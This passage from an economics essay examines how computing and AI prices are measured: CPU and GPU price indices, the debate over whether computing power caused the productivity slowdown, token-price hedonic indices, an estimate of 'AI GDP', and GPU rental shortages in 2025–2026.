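Including GPUs could restore the gap after 2015, because their cost kept falling by 17% a year. These chips were originally designed for graphics, but they do many calculations in parallel, which suits machine learning. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the economy's computing ran on GPUs, so they built three combined indices, each assuming a different share for GPUs.

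In the low-growth index, GPUs do 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grows by 10% a year, reaching 5% by the end. In the high-growth index, their share grows by 30% a year and reaches 50%. The third index uses the GPU share of performance in the Top500 list of supercomputers, which reaches 45%. After 2015, the low-growth index falls by about 4% a year, the Top500 index by 13% and the high-growth index by 17%, compared with 3% for the official index. There is little evidence for any of the three GPU shares, and supercomputers are hardly typical of business computing.

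The way the authors combine the chips also exaggerates the fall. The high-growth index falls slightly faster than GPU prices (17.4% a year against 17.0%), even though CPU prices fall by only 3%. An average of the two price changes would lie between them, but the authors average price levels, so the index also falls whenever the assumed share of the cheaper chip rises, just as a unit value index falls when customers move from texts to data. The effect is larger with the alternative break years. After 2017, CPU and GPU prices both fall by 13% to 14% a year, but the high-growth index falls by 25%.

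Counting that shift as a price cut makes sense if a computation on a GPU can replace one on a CPU. This is often possible when training a neural network, but not for much ordinary software. Averaging the two rates of change instead, with the GPU share assumed to be a constant 50%, gives a fall of about 10% a year after 2015, which is still three times the official rate.

### Was computing power holding productivity back?

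Coyle and Hampton use these results to test whether slower progress in computing caused the productivity slowdown. If it had, the price of computing should have started falling more slowly in the mid-2000s, when productivity growth weakened. They date this change to the mid-2010s and conclude that computing power is "not the binding constraint on growth". They think the constraint is more likely to lie in how firms organise their work and in the other investments that new technology requires.

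The timing argument is weak. In their main regression, the CPU average falls by 36% a year up to 2005 and 19% a year after that, and the slowdown is statistically significant for three of the four scores. But according to the working paper's abstract, the slowdown came in the mid-2010s, "but not earlier". The results with alternative break years support that claim better, because they show a fall of 29% a year before 2006 and 25% a year from then until 2013.

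The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates the slowdown to 2010. Hampton mentions a slight slowdown around 2010 and another since 2015, and dates the wider productivity slowdown to 2008. The two-year gap between 2008 and 2010 is much less persuasive than a gap of ten years.

Performance growth also slowed early for some users. The integer speed score grew by 33% a year before 2005, 17% from 2005 to 2015 and 9% afterwards. Growth in the integer rate score, which benefits from extra cores, rose from 32% to 42% a year before falling to 20%. A firm whose software could not divide its work between cores would have noticed slower progress from about 2005, just as US productivity growth weakened.

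The size of the effect supports the authors' argument better than its timing does. If computing makes up 1% of firms' costs, a 36% annual fall in its price saves them 0.36% of their costs a year, and a 19% fall saves 0.19%. The difference is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, while US productivity growth slowed by about 1.8 points. Slower progress in chips could explain most of that slowdown only if cheap computing raised productivity far more than its share of costs suggests, for instance by speeding up innovation elsewhere.

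Ruling out computing power does not show that organisation is the real constraint, because the price series contains no information about how firms are run. On that point, Coyle and Hampton rely on evidence from other research that only a minority of firms manage to adopt digital technologies and use them to raise productivity. They also note that the newest AI models need rapidly growing amounts of computing, so a conclusion about the years up to 2022 may not hold for firms that depend on those models.

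## Measuring AI services and computing, 2023 to 2026

AI services run on much the same rented computers as other cloud services, and improvements in those computers are already hard to capture in official price indices. When a cloud company replaces one product with another, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes in its producer price index that the price changed by the average for similar products. In November 2017, for example, Amazon launched virtual machines that it said were 14% faster than the previous generation at the same price. The quality-adjusted price fell by about 12%, but the BLS method would show no fall if similar products kept their prices.

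In 2023 BLS economists tested hedonic adjustment as an alternative. They applied Byrne, Corrado and Sichel's quarter-by-quarter regressions to the hourly prices of virtual machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google between spring 2017 and spring 2019. Amazon's quality-adjusted prices changed in only two of the eight quarters, falling by 3% and later rising by 7%. Microsoft's never moved by more than 5% in a quarter, and Google's hardly moved. None of these changes was statistically significant.

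A better method does not always show a steep fall in prices, and this result fits Coyle and Hampton's account of cloud prices levelling off. Oddly, from late 2018 the regressions implied that a higher Amazon rating for processor power lowered a machine's price. But a second version, which replaced the rating with technical features such as clock speed, gave similar price changes. The BLS presented the models as something it might adopt later, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, still describes them as an exploration.

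### Coyle and Poquiz on AI

AI companies often improve a service after its launch, through user feedback and further training, without changing the price. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue that standard deflators may miss these gains. Hedonic adjustment works best for goods such as cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable, whereas the quality of an AI service is hard to observe and changes quickly.

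Even with a perfect deflator, statisticians need revenue figures to deflate, and the data on AI spending are poor. Business surveys combine purchases of AI with other software services. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys typically do not measure how much firms spend on it. Firms also get AI inside products such as Microsoft 365, with no separate payment for statisticians to record. Most households pay nothing. According to Coyle and Poquiz's figures for May 2025, OpenAI had 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and about 400 million weekly users.

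AI could reduce measured output. If a chatbot assesses patients accurately and saves them an appointment, there are fewer transactions to measure, although the patients are no worse off.

Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to start by collecting transaction or administrative data on the AI services that firms buy. To adjust prices for quality, they suggest using performance benchmarks, customer ratings and content that users post online. Records of individual transactions could help where sellers personalise prices, and time-use surveys could show how much time AI saves people. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economic activity, lists AI as a distinct type of software, but statisticians still need a price index for it, which Coyle and Poquiz do not estimate.

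### How fast are AI prices falling?

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They grouped models by their score on an index of eight benchmarks and tracked the cheapest model in each group. For models about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, the lowest price fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or about 97% a year.

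A matched-model index, which compares each product's price only with its own earlier price, would miss most of this. Developers of closed models, which others can't run without permission, rarely change a price after launch, and fewer than 2% of these prices changed in an average week. New versions often cost the same as the ones they replace, as when Anthropic followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet.

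To measure how much such an index misses, Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with 4,605 benchmark scores. No benchmark covers every model, so the first step was to estimate each model's capability from all its scores together:

logit(score) = a × (capability − difficulty) + error

The logit is a transformation that stretches out differences between scores near 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own value of *a*, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The second step was a hedonic regression:

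log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect + error

The month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. Zhu estimated the regression over rolling 13-month windows so that the premium for capability, *b*, could change too.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index fell by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price rose, which added 0.07 a year to the logarithm of the hedonic index, but better models subtracted 0.58. The net result was a fall of 0.51 a year, or 40%.

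The fall was uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so the annual rate is a poor predictor of future changes.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The table converts these estimates to annual percentages.

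| Source | What the estimate tracks | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Each model's own price | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu | All models, adjusted for capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 40% |
| Zhu | Cheapest model above median capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 37% |
| Zhu | Cheapest model in the top quarter | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 57% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark performance | To 2025 | 80–90% |
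| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest GPT-4-class model | Two years to 2025 | About 97% |

*Capability thresholds in Zhu's rows are those of January 2025.*

Zhu's own figures for the cheapest models are much lower, so tracking only the cheapest model does not explain why the last two figures are so high. Prices may have fallen faster in 2023 and 2024. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell by about 58% a year between March 2023 and January 2025.

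Zhu's main index counts every listing equally, regardless of usage. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, a simpler hedonic index fell by 86% a year without weights and by 95% when weighted by tokens. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the results suggest that 40% may be too low for the models people actually use.

### The cost of a completed task

The cost of a task to the buyer depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use many more tokens. If the price per token halves but an answer takes 2.2 times as many tokens, the answer costs 10% more.

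The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) reported that this effect had stopped the fall in the price of a completed task. The November revision withdraws that finding. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the resulting estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. Zhu also cut the main estimate from 52% to 40% a year after finding that a change of data source had produced the apparent drop in August 2026.

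### Why tokens differ from bytes

The price of a given capability fell, but the average price OpenRouter's customers paid changed little. In 2025 they paid about $1 per million tokens for the text they sent and between $2 and $4 for the text they received, according to Demirer and colleagues. Over the year, the median benchmark score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44, so customers took much of the gain as better models instead of lower bills.

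None of these papers compares tokens with bytes, but the comparison suggests that an average price can either overstate or understate a fall in prices. In British telecoms, the average price per byte fell faster than any of the other indices because customers moved to services that cost less per byte. The average price per token on OpenRouter held steady because customers moved to more capable models, so applying Option B's method to tokens would have shown almost no fall in 2025.

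The average price began to fall in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. American businesses using Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%. Part of the drop came from price cuts, including an 80% cut on an OpenAI model, and part came from customers choosing simpler models. The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. An average price may now overstate the fall in AI prices, as it did in telecoms. Ramp and OpenRouter have different customers, so their figures do not form a continuous series.

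### Do benchmark scores measure value?

All the quality-adjusted estimates depend on benchmark scores, which may not reflect what a model is worth to its users. Developers may train models on the test questions, deliberately or not, which raises the scores without making the models more useful. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six of the nine that could be tested behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with training on the test questions but does not prove it.

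Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in prices shrank from 40–59%, depending on how Zhu allowed for errors in the capability estimates, to 29–32%. The change in the main 40% estimate was not statistically significant. Price estimates can change even when the ranking does not, because a hedonic regression also depends on how far apart the models' capabilities are. For example, it treats the third model very differently if the capabilities are 1, 2 and 10 rather than 1, 2 and 3.

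Buyers' choices also suggest that the scores leave something out. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost 87% less than closed models with similar scores and other features, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. Buyers may care about abilities that the benchmarks miss, or about privacy, support and reputation. In either case, the cheapest model with a given score is not a full substitute for the others, and an index that tracks its price will probably overstate the fall in prices.

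Not every user needs a higher score. The models that OpenRouter's customers used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation. A hedonic index partly allows for this because it values capability at the premium sellers charge for it. That premium roughly halved during the period Zhu studied, from 0.80 to 0.44 log points per standard deviation in the main estimate.

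Benchmarks based on paid work might reflect economic value more closely. Zhu's data include two designed for this purpose, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but they cover only eleven and twelve, respectively, of the 782 models with capability estimates.

### An estimate of the whole AI economy

Coyle and Poquiz also complained that spending data do not isolate AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoid those data by starting from electricity use. They combine projections of how much power American AI data centres use with each type of chip's power needs and share of the chip stock to estimate how many hours the chips ran. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

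The often-quoted figure of $250 billion is what they call "AI GDP". They treat the AI industry as an island that buys electricity and labour from the rest of the economy. For lack of better data, they assume that companies use half their computing to train models and half to run them for customers. They count the training half, $110 billion, as investment, and value the services sold to customers at 1.5 times the cost of the other half, or $164 billion. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour leaves about $251 billion in current dollars. Spending on chips and data centres does not change the total, because it is added as investment and subtracted as imports.

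To measure real growth, they built a deflator from the OpenRouter data, using the price of the cheapest model in each performance group. It fell by 97% a year, or about 35-fold. But models' responses to benchmark questions had become 2.2 times as long each year, so they reduced the fall to 94%, or 16-fold. Spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, so the real output of AI services grew nearly 39-fold.

For training, they used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and better algorithms made each unit nearly three times as effective, so real training output grew almost ninefold. The average of the two is about 24-fold, which gives the growth rate above 2,000%. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) note in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that algorithmic progress contributed more than new data centres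 or better chips.

These growth rates are very sensitive to the deflator. If the price per token fell by 40% in 2025, as in Zhu's main index, and responses became 2.2 times longer, the output of AI services grew by about 80%. With Zhu's usage-weighted figure, a 95% fall, output grew by about 2,300%.

Even a correct growth rate would be a poor guide to AI's contribution to GDP. Korinek and McKelvey put American AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 prices, about the size of the entire US economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. Businesses also buy much of it as an input, so under double deflation most of the correction would cancel out. If all the quality gains had passed into final products, real US GDP would have grown about 4 percentage points faster in 2025, but Korinek and McKelvey treat this as an upper bound. They do not claim that mismeasured AI has yet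 had a material effect on headline GDP, but they expect the problem to grow if AI starts to replace labour instead of assisting it.

### Rental prices and the shortage of chips

Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant. They estimate that the cost of a unit of computing fell by about 23% in 2025, entirely because companies moved to newer chips. Actual rents have changed a great deal since then.

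The H100, an Nvidia GPU launched in 2022, rented for $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts in October 2025. By March 2026 the price was $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Older chips normally become cheaper as better ones arrive, so an increase of almost 40% in five months points to a shortage. On-demand capacity had sold out across all types of GPU.

Price increases continued into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius announced that from 1 October it would raise its hourly on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for the newer B200 (TMTPost, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). But list prices can be misleading. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transactions was $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

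By late 2026 the signs from the server rental market were mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. But one measure of the B200's rental price rose 4.7% in the last full week of November, to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

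Coyle and Hampton concluded that computing power was not the binding constraint on growth across the whole economy up to 2022. That was clearly not true for AI developers in early 2026, when some could not rent chips at all. The shortage's direct cost to the wider economy was small. Korinek and McKelvey's $219 billion is about 0.7% of US GDP, so a 40% rise in every AI rental price would have added costs of less than 0.3% of GDP. The shortage could have reduced growth by much more only if it kept other firms from using AI that would have made them more productive, and rental prices do not measure how often that happened.
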